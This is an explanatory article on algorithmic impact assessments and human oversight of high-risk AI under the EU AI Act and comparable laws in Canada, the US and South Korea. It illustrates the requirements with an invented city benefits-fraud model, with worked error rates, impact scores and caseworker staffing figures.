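# Algorithmic impact assessment and human oversight of high-risk AI: how they work and whether they catch errors

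## What high-risk AI, impact assessment and human oversight mean

Algorithmic impact assessment and human oversight are two safeguards against harm from AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare payment or medical treatment. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented examination, begun before a system goes into use, of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation behind it will do about that. Human oversight is the monitoring of a system by people who can understand, correct, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires human oversight for every system in its "high-risk" category and an impact assessment for some of them. These safeguards assume that an organisation looking for harm in advance will find it and that a person watching the outputs will notice the wrong ones.

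In an invented example, a city receives 10,000 benefit claims a month. A model flags 1,000 for investigation and passes the other 9,000 on for payment. Of the flagged claims, 300 are in order and were flagged wrongly. The model also missed 200 claims that it should have flagged among those it passed.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that warrant investigation | 700 | 200 | 900 |
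| Claims in order | 300 | 8,800 | 9,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The model is wrong 500 times in 10,000, so its seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But three in ten of its flags are mistakes, which would matter more to a claimant who has just received a letter about an investigation. A real city would not have this table, because it learns whether a flag was right only after someone has looked into the claim, and it learns little about the claims the model passed unless it checks a sample of them.

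A caseworker reviews each flag and decides whether an investigation should go ahead. The caseworker is the overseer, the person the city has assigned to provide human oversight. Because the caseworker sees only flagged claims, a careful review can catch the 300 wrong flags but not the 200 missed claims.

The other roles have legal names. Under the AI Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company built the city's model and sells it under its own brand, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city's own data team built the model and the city runs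 it under its own name, the city is both. The claimants are the affected persons because the model's outputs affect them, though they neither chose the model nor run it.

The provider has the heavier duties. According to Data Protection Report's legal explainer *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), before the product reaches the market the provider must assess and reduce its risks, compile technical documentation, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. The deployer's duties concern how it uses the system, and include telling people that AI plays a part in decisions about them and assigning competent overseers. A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code, as the city would if it used a general-purpose chatbot to sort claims or put its own name on another company's high-risk system.

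### How a system becomes high-risk

"High-risk" is a legal category that doesn't depend on a system's error rate, so a benefits model is high-risk even if it is excellent, and a film recommender doesn't become high-risk by being bad. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview places the category second of four levels, below practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, and above systems that carry limited risk or almost none.

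Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk, and the European Commission interprets it in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The software must first be an AI system as the Act defines it, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only executes rules that people wrote is outside the Act. Classification then depends on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them.

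An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws covering products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system qualifies if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second is through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Other uses in these areas are not covered by the annex unless the Commission formally amends it.

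Point 5(a) of Annex III covers welfare systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A system that only picks out claims for a second look, as the city's model does, can also be high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, which is almost exactly the city's case, a system looks for irregularities or signs of fraud in applications for, say, sickness benefit, and a human case handler takes over whenever it flags one. The Commission classes that system as high-risk because a flag determines which applications face scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

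That seems right, since a claimant who waits two months for rent money is harmed even if the caseworker eventually clears the file. The wording of the annex also supports this reading. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but point 5(a) has no such exemption.

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions:

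- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as translating applications or spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by tidying the language of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a case handler will need.

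The four exemptions cover systems that are thought not to materially influence the outcome. The distinction can be subtle. In the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that gives a case handler the applicant's age is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers shape the decision.

The city's model does not qualify for the exemption. First, its flags are evaluations of particular cases, and the Commission treats scores, rankings and case-specific recommendations as more than procedural or preparatory work. Second, the exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A model that uses claimants' data to predict whose claims are suspect is almost certainly profiling them. According to the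 Commission, a customs system that scores shipments by route and contents is not profiling, because it evaluates goods.

The weak point of Article 6(3) is that providers are the first to assess whether they must carry the heavier duties. The provider documents its reasoning and registers the system in the EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Having a caseworker review the model's output before it affects a claimant does not change the system's classification. The European Commission argues in the draft that classification depends on what a system is for, which a human reviewer does not alter. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason for treating the system as low-risk.

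Human review still has a smaller role in the draft. Human involvement can help to show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, and some of the exemptions rely heavily on it. For example, software that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The Commission assumes that case handlers who have a summary will still go back to the reports. Whether they do is an empirical question, and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output over other evidence, is a reason to doubt it.

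The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation in July. It had not adopted a final version as of 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The benefits example is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of how regulators will see the city's model.

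### When the EU duties begin

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's assessment and oversight duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so a provider or deployer can run such a system without an impact assessment or a human overseer and not breach the Act.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. Six days before the first of those dates, an amending law came into force, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It sets new dates:

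- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, the city's model among them
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems

The legislators said they granted the extension mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The standards matter because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The new dates are still fixed and, as Legal 500 points out, do not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

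Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model lawfully entered the market or went into service. If the city's supplier sells its first copy in 2027 and keeps the design unchanged, a second city could apparently buy the same product in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

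A provider that finds that its model wrongly flags 300 people a month has a reason to delay the redesign that would fix the problem, because a significant change makes the full set of duties apply sooner.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which will follow an official template. The European Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 and confirms that the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

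### Where the two safeguards come from

The city has duties in the meantime, because both safeguards developed from older laws, some of which already apply to it.

Impact assessment began in environmental policy. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects, and of the alternatives, before they go ahead. The European Community adopted a similar directive in 1985. The US Act has a limit that matters for later forms of impact assessment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Act governs how an agency reaches its decision but does not require it to choose the least harmful option, so an agency may go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage.

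During the 1990s, privacy officials in Canada, New Zealand and Australia applied the method to personal data. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The regulation lists systematic automated evaluation of people as one such case when it leads to decisions that seriously affect them. The city very probably has to carry out such an assessment today.

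AI impact assessment also draws on human rights policy. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, companies should identify the harm they may do to people's rights, prevent or reduce it, and account for what they did. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note of ethics advice for researchers, traces a line from those principles to the AI Act. In practice, this widens what assessors must consider. A privacy assessment of the city's model would start from how the city handles claimants' data, but in a fundamental rights assessment they must also consider whether wrong flags fall more often on one ethnic group, or leave families without money for food.

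Human oversight requirements developed from limits on purely automated decisions. A French law of January 1978 barred public bodies and companies from basing a decision about a person's conduct solely on automated processing that profiled that person. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive made the idea a right across member states. Article 22 of the GDPR continues it, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

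Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having someone approve whatever the machine produced. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, the city's flag might also count as a decision if caseworkers accept nearly every flag, although the court ruled on credit, not welfare.

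So the same caseworker has a different legal effect under each law. Under the GDPR, a reviewer with real power over the outcome can take the city's decisions outside Article 22. Under the AI Act, the model stays high-risk no matter who reviews its flags. The city must have a reviewer from December 2027, or from August 2030 for a model already in service.

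## How an algorithmic impact assessment is carried out

Before caseworkers start reviewing an algorithm's flags, the city should carry out an impact assessment to find out what a wrong flag would do to a claimant. Governments and standards bodies have written many versions of the procedure, with largely the same order of steps. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, for instance, start with screening and scoping, followed by a report, an expert audit, publication and repeated review.

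### From the trigger to a list of harms

Someone first decides whether a system needs an assessment, usually from a short description of its purpose. The threshold is low in Canada's federal government, where the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that only support a decision. Under the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, staff fill in the full form only if a decision-maker directs them to after reading a separate threshold assessment.

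A mistake in screening is hard to detect later. If the city's project team describes the model as a way of sorting the queue, and the person screening it doesn't ask what happens to claims at the front of the queue, there will be no assessment and no record that one was needed.

The assessors next describe the system and its use, drawing on the supplier's documentation and on the people who handle claims. The description must cover the whole process, because the harm from an error depends on it. Two cities could run identical software, but one might suspend payment as soon as the model flags a claim while the other keeps paying until an investigator finds something. A wrongly flagged claimant would lose rent money in the first city but only receive a worrying letter in the second. Assessors who described only the software would rate the two the same. The software itself can be hard to describe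 if the supplier treats its scoring method as a trade secret.

The assessors use that description to work out who is exposed to the system's errors. This includes claimants, the partners and children who live on the same money, and caseworkers, whose jobs may change. A list of these groups with each one's error rate is useful because an overall rate can hide large differences between them. The city's model wrongly flags 300 of the 9,100 claims that are in order, or 3.3%. Suppose that 1,000 of those claims come from recent migrants and that 120 of the wrong flags fall on them. Their rate is then 12%, while everyone else's is 2.2%. A city that doesn't record who is a recent migrant cannot make this comparison, and its assessors may conclude from the 3.3% that nothing is wrong.

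For each group, the assessors then rank the harms by estimating how likely and how severe each one is. The likelihood estimates are unreliable before launch because they usually come from the supplier's tests on other people's claims. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. An upsetting letter that nearly every flagged claimant receives then scores 5 (5 × 1), the same as an eviction that almost never happens (1 × 5), though nobody at the city would think them equally important. The scales only put harms in order, so multiplying the scores doesn't produce a meaningful measure. It is safer to keep severity separate and examine the worst harms however rare they seem.

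### Safeguards, consultation and the decision to proceed

The assessors use the ranked list to see where the city needs safeguards. They should then produce a set of measures, each with a person responsible for it and an estimate of the harm that remains. Some of the best measures don't change the model. If the city keeps paying claimants during an investigation, it removes most of the harm from all 300 wrong flags, though it may never recover some overpayments. If it also investigates a random sample of the claims that the model passed, it can estimate how many the model should have flagged.

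Assessors can overrate human review more easily than any other safeguard. If they lower the risk from high to low because a caseworker checks every flag, they are assuming a high catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. Knowing that a caseworker checks every flag isn't enough to establish that rate. If the system wrongly flags 300 claimants a month, 30 still face a needless investigation at a catch rate of 90%, and 270 do at 10%.

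Consultation shows the draft to people who know things its authors don't. A welfare adviser might point out that cleaners on irregular shifts report a different income every month, which a model could easily misclassify as fraud. The city should end up with a list of objections and its answer to each. It gains little if it consults only other departments or asks for claimants' views after the design is fixed.

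The organisation that wanted the system then usually decides whether to go ahead, go ahead on conditions or drop the project, though some places have rules on who must sign off. The GDPR provides one of the few outside checks. If a city's data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the city cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. Timing matters as much as authority, because a city that has already signed a five-year contract and promised its councillors savings will find it hard to drop the project.

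In Canada, departments should do the assessment twice, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated in May 2026). They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, to check that the answers still match what they built.

### Publication and later review

Canadian departments must publish the final results in English and French on the government's open data portal. Outsiders can then check what the department wrote down, but nothing it left out. The EU relies mainly on notification, in which the results go to a regulator. This is faster and protects confidential material, but a regulator that receives thousands of forms may read few of them.

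The last step is to repeat the assessment, using what the organisation has learned from complaints, monitoring and overrides. Canadian departments must repeat it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, work in a fast-changing environment or have a high impact level.

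A schedule is useful because many important changes don't look like changes to the system. Suppose the city loses half its caseworkers, so each remaining one has half as long to review each flag. The software is the same and the supplier sends no update notice, but the caseworkers' review, which the assessment relied on as a safeguard, is now much weaker.

### Canada's scoring tool

Canada's assessment is a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places a system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. New federal systems have had to comply with the directive since April 2020, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest revision of the directive and its questionnaire to June 2025.

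The risk questions cover six areas:

- *Project*: why the department wants to automate, whom the programme serves and whether it needs new legal authority
- *System*: what the system can do, who built and configured it, and who is accountable for it
- *Algorithm*: whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, and how it treats protected characteristics such as race
- *Decision*: the field the decision belongs to, such as social assistance or immigration
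- *Impact*: how far the decision affects rights, dignity, health and income, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them
- *Data*: where the data comes from, how sensitive it is and whether it represents the people concerned

The sum of these points is the raw impact score. The mitigation score comes from four questions on consultation, worth up to 10 points, and 37 on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, worth up to 67. The maximum is therefore 77. The two scores combine as follows:

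- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the full deduction, and fewer points earn none. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score of 169, determines the impact level.

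| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score | Must a person make the final decision? (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | No |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | No |
| III | High | 51–75% | Yes |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Yes |

Only federal institutions must use the tool, but its licence lets anyone use it, so the city could score its own model. The right-hand column below is invented because the official page gives the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer.

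| Area | Questions | Maximum | The city's model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 84 |

Suppose the city also earns 50 mitigation points, too few for the deduction. Its current score is 84 out of 169, or 49.7%, which is Level II.

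Changing one answer could determine whether a claimant is entitled to a human decision. The city answered no to the question of whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. If it answered yes, and that answer is worth three points, as it was in an earlier version of the questionnaire, the score would rise to 87, or 51.5%. The model would then be at Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

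The city could also return to Level II without changing that answer. With 12 more mitigation points it would have 62, and the deduction would cut 87 to just under 74, or 43.8%. Some of those points could come from valuable measures, such as a log of overrides or training on automation bias. None need to come from consultation, because a department that consults nobody can still earn 67 points, more than it needs for the full deduction.

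Another rule is that staff who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. I worry about the incentive this scoring creates.

A system gets a lower risk score when staff know less about it. The revised questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) reduce this problem a little by requiring staff who are unsure whether their data is biased or representative to explain why. Another question covers the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, so the city would have to consider its 300 wrong flags and 200 missed claims.

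Published assessments show how much depends on the person filling in the form. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorted a backlog of unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicted whether each claimant's benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so that the department could close the "no change" cases. The project scored 27 points and was rated Level II, which required an outside peer review and a public notice.

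Employment and Social Development Canada reported 30 points for a later project of the same kind, but rated it Level I, which required neither. This is probably because the maximum score had risen between versions of the tool. An older page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives a maximum of 126, which would put 30 points at 23.8%. The same official completed both forms, and answered yes to the question about public scrutiny the first time and no the second. Another yes would have added three points and raised the later project to 26.2%, which is Level II.

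The written answers are more troubling than the points. When asked why the later system would have little effect on people's rights, and then on their equality and dignity, the department gave the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload both times. It also reported that the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. But the department had put the chance of any change at about 10% in the earlier form, so a rule that labelled every claim "no change" would also be right about nine times in ten. Without a breakdown of the errors, nobody can tell how much better the model is than that rule. The department did plan random manual checks of the claims it expected not to change, which is the right way to find out.

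The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from Dubai and Ghana. But Canada publishes the answers along with the points assigned to each, so anyone can find the weak ones.

### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, required by Article 27 of the AI Act, does not produce a score. Only some deployers must carry out the assessment. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the high-risk systems they use that are listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also do an assessment. A private company that uses AI to choose whom to hire is using a high-risk system but normally does not have to do an assessment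 under this article.

The city is a public body, so it would have to set out six things before first using its model:

- the process in which it will use the system, from the arrival of a claim to the end of an investigation
- how long and how often it will use the system, here every month with no planned end
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information that the provider must supply
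- how it will put human oversight into practice, following the provider's instructions
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its handling of complaints

Unlike the full procedure, this list doesn't include alternatives to the system, a level of risk at which the city must stop, or consultation, which the Act only suggests in its preamble. A deployer could describe a serious harm accurately, explain its complaints procedure and go ahead with the system.

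The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submit a completed template. A narrow exemption covers systems that an authority has urgently allowed into use for reasons such as public security. The city doesn't need the authority's approval and doesn't have to publish the full assessment, but public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in the EU database. The city can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update the information when any of the six elements changes.

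The European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for the template, has not issued a final version. According to the Commission's November 2026 notice, the draft is open for comment until mid-January 2027.

The 2026 amendments also changed how the assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, which the city very probably has to carry out already. The original EU AI Act required the new assessment to "complement" the older one wherever the two overlapped, and left deployers to work out how. The amended Act lets them cross-refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. The city still has to carry out both assessments, but it can avoid pointless work by reusing its account of what data the model processes. If it also reuses the list of harms, it may carry over an analysis that privacy staff wrote with data leaks in mind, and fail to consider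 what happens to a family whose payment stops.

### Other methods for weighing harm

Article 27 leaves deployers to decide how severe a harm is and whether it is acceptable, so they need a method from another source. The most general is ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on AI impact assessment. It advises organisations on when to assess, whom to make responsible, and how to document a system's data, setting, benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. The guidance is general enough for any company to fit into its existing management procedures, so it too leaves the company to judge how severe a harm is and whether to accept it.

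In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted HUDERIA, which is also voluntary. Assessors first analyse the context, including whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem at all. They then engage stakeholders, assess risks and impacts, and draw up a mitigation plan. They judge the severity of a harm by its gravity, the number of people it affects and how far it can be reversed, and they also consider its probability. The city would therefore distinguish a delayed payment, which it can make good, from a lost tenancy, which it mostly can't.

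The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which researchers at Utrecht University developed in 2021, resembles a legal argument. A team of people from different professions discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the outputs. For each fundamental right the algorithm affects, the team then considers how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the aim justifies the interference.

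That last part suits a benefits model better than a risk score does. In a risk score, the city can use good documentation to offset the harm to claimants. Under FRAIA, it would have to explain why it needs the model instead of an alternative such as checking a random sample of claims. But two careful teams could discuss the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have a number for an outsider to challenge.

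### Assessment duties in the United States and South Korea

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, potential impacts, costs, plans for reassessment and the results of an independent review. An official must also accept the remaining risk in writing. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were to stop using any high-impact system that fell short, unless they had a waiver. This gives the assessment more force than Article 27 does, at least on paper, although agencies grant their own waivers.

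Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made it the first US state with a broad assessment duty for private companies, requiring annual impact assessments of high-risk systems. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before those duties were due to start. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law has no impact assessment requirement and attributes the change to criticism that the obligations would stifle innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The new law was to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delayed it.

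California has gone the other way, through privacy law. Rules that its privacy agency approved in July 2025, and that took effect in January 2026, require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including automated technology that makes significant decisions about people. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that they began before the rules took effect. The duty doesn't apply to public bodies such as the city. *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (Wagner, 2025) explains that the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business relies on the output without human involvement. A company with a genuine reviewer could therefore fall outside this trigger for an assessment, an exception that the EU's high-risk category lacks, though other uses of the data might still require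 an assessment.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is less strict. Companies that offer products or services using high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand. When buying products, public bodies are to give preference to those that have been assessed. If the city were in South Korea, its supplier would therefore have a commercial reason to assess the model before selling it, although the supplier would know much less than the city about what happens to a claimant after a flag.

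## Who does the assessing and the overseeing

No one person is likely to know both how a model scores a claim and what happens to the claimant afterwards, so an assessment needs a team. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that a multidisciplinary team complete Canada's impact assessment questionnaire. It also requires departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage of a project, before they build or buy anything.

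### The assessment team

The system owner in the city would be the head of the benefits service, who can explain why the city wants the model and can change the process around it. If the owner stays out of the assessment, the team may recommend that payments continue during an investigation, but nobody will have to act on the recommendation. The owner also has the most to gain from a favourable result, so other people need a real say in the assessment.

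An experienced benefits officer knows why honest claims can look odd, such as when someone suddenly changes address because their marriage has broken down. A programmer might take that change as a sign of fraud. A data scientist runs the model on the city's own past claims and breaks the errors down by group. Without a data scientist, the city has to trust the supplier's claim of 95% accuracy.

The lawyer or data protection officer works out which laws apply and whether the city may use the data. This can determine what the data scientist can test. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, the city needs data on ethnicity, which privacy law protects strictly. In their 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council allowed deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if it is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The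 deployer must delete the data afterwards and cannot pass it to other parties, so the city would apparently have to run the test itself instead of sending the data to its supplier. The amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. A team without a lawyer might assume that the law forbids the comparison and never run it.

The team also needs a welfare adviser or someone else who can speak for claimants. The city would consult advisers on the draft anyway, but an adviser on the team can influence which harms the draft covers. Officials on secure salaries may rate a three-week delay in payment as minor. Canadian departments are supposed to involve their diversity and inclusion specialists, who can help with bias but are civil servants themselves.

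An independent reviewer then checks the team's work, and a senior official decides whether the city can accept the remaining risk. That official must be free to refuse and must answer for the decision; otherwise the approval is only a formality. The caseworkers who will review the flags should also join before launch, because they can tell the team whether the planned review would fit into a working day.

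### From the assessment to the caseworkers' instructions

The assessment helps claimants only if its findings reach the caseworkers. Suppose the team has confirmed that the model tends to flag cleaners on irregular shifts. The caseworkers need that finding turned into an instruction about something they can see in the file. For example, if a flag is based on changing income, they should compare the payslips with the employer's rota before approving an investigation.

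Without such instructions, overseers have to invent their own way of checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for mistakes the AI was prone to, concentrated on borderline cases, or picked answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

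Choosing tests because they are enjoyable is understandable, but it has nothing to do with where the errors are. When asked what would help, workshop participants said they wanted a clear account of their task, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. An assessment can supply the first two. The workshops did not test whether meeting these needs would help overseers catch more errors.

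The assessment also gives the city a figure to compare the caseworkers' decisions with. If it expects 300 of every 1,000 flags to be wrong, careful caseworkers should override about 30% of all flags. In a typical month, chance alone would move the number of wrong flags by about 15 in either direction (√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5). The city could set alert thresholds at 250 and 350 overrides and almost never get an alert by chance.

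Fewer than 250 overrides might mean that the model has improved, or that caseworkers are approving flags without reading the files. More than 350 might mean that the model is wrongly flagging a new kind of claim, or that caseworkers are rejecting flags too freely. The same percentages would work less well for individuals, because a caseworker who handles a third of the flags would fall outside 25–35% by chance about one month in twenty. A single alert would therefore not prove carelessness.

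An alert needs a named recipient who can pause the model. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system following the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, report back to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also suspend its use and inform the market surveillance authority.

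The city then uses the caseworkers' records in its next review of the assessment. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada's proposals for revising its directive, would have departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. A count of overrides alone wouldn't be much use for this. If caseworkers also record their reasons, and 90 of 280 overrides in a month cite changing income, the city can ask the supplier to fix how the system handles it and can revise its own estimate of the harm to shift workers.

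Override records include only the errors that caseworkers noticed. Reviewers also need the results of investigations that found nothing, or they may conclude that the model made no other errors.

### Competence, training, authority and support

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require deployers to assign oversight of Annex III systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). To be competent, the city's caseworkers would have to know benefit law as well as the model. Their training would cover the errors that this particular model makes. They would also need the authority to reject a flag without first persuading a manager, and support in the form of enough time, access to the full file and a colleague to ask.

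Those are interpretations, because the article itself sets no qualification, hours of training or maximum caseload. According to a piece from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart might show that the city has a caseworker and who manages them, but not whether the caseworker has ever had training on the model or has time to use it.

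The EU institutions' data protection regulator, the EDPS (2026), expects more in its checklist on human intervention. It wants organisations to define and document oversight clearly and support it with training, suitable working practices and technical safeguards, all more formal where the risk is high. The checklist isn't binding on a city, but it would be a sensible starting point. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, as one would expect when they have only general wording to work from.

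Article 26(2) may also omit an important condition, since it does not clearly require overseers to intend to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work by Sterz and others, who argue that an effective overseer needs this intention as well as the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, and control over their own conduct, which an exhausted overseer lacks. The article's requirement of authority corresponds to the power to intervene, competence and training correspond to knowledge, and support can help with self-control. A well-trained caseworker with full authority may still approve a doubtful flag because a rejection takes longer to write up.

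A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators made the change because they considered a strict duty unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small companies in particular.

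The city could therefore satisfy Article 4 with an online course that some of its caseworkers didn't understand. But the legislators didn't change Article 26, so once it applies, offering a course won't be enough if the person reviewing the flags still lacks the necessary competence.

### How many caseworkers the city needs

Time is the part of "support" that is easiest to calculate. Suppose that a proper review takes 20 minutes, in which the caseworker reads the claim, finds out what triggered the flag, checks the evidence and records a decision. The number of caseworkers needed is then:

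flags per month × minutes per flag ÷ (60 × review hours per caseworker)

Reviewing 1,000 flags a month at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. If each caseworker has 120 hours a month for reviews after leave, meetings and phone calls, the city needs 2.8 caseworkers, or three in practice.

If the city has only one caseworker, that person can spend 7.2 minutes on each flag. If the caseworker spends 20 minutes on each instead, 360 flags will be reviewed and 640 will not. If the 300 wrong flags are spread evenly, only 108 of them will be among those 360, so even a caseworker who never makes a mistake will catch at most 36% of them. If the city investigates the other 640 claimants without review, 192 of them will be investigated needlessly. If it holds those investigations until the flags are reviewed, the backlog will grow by 640 every month, and claimants whose payments have stopped will go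 without money for longer.

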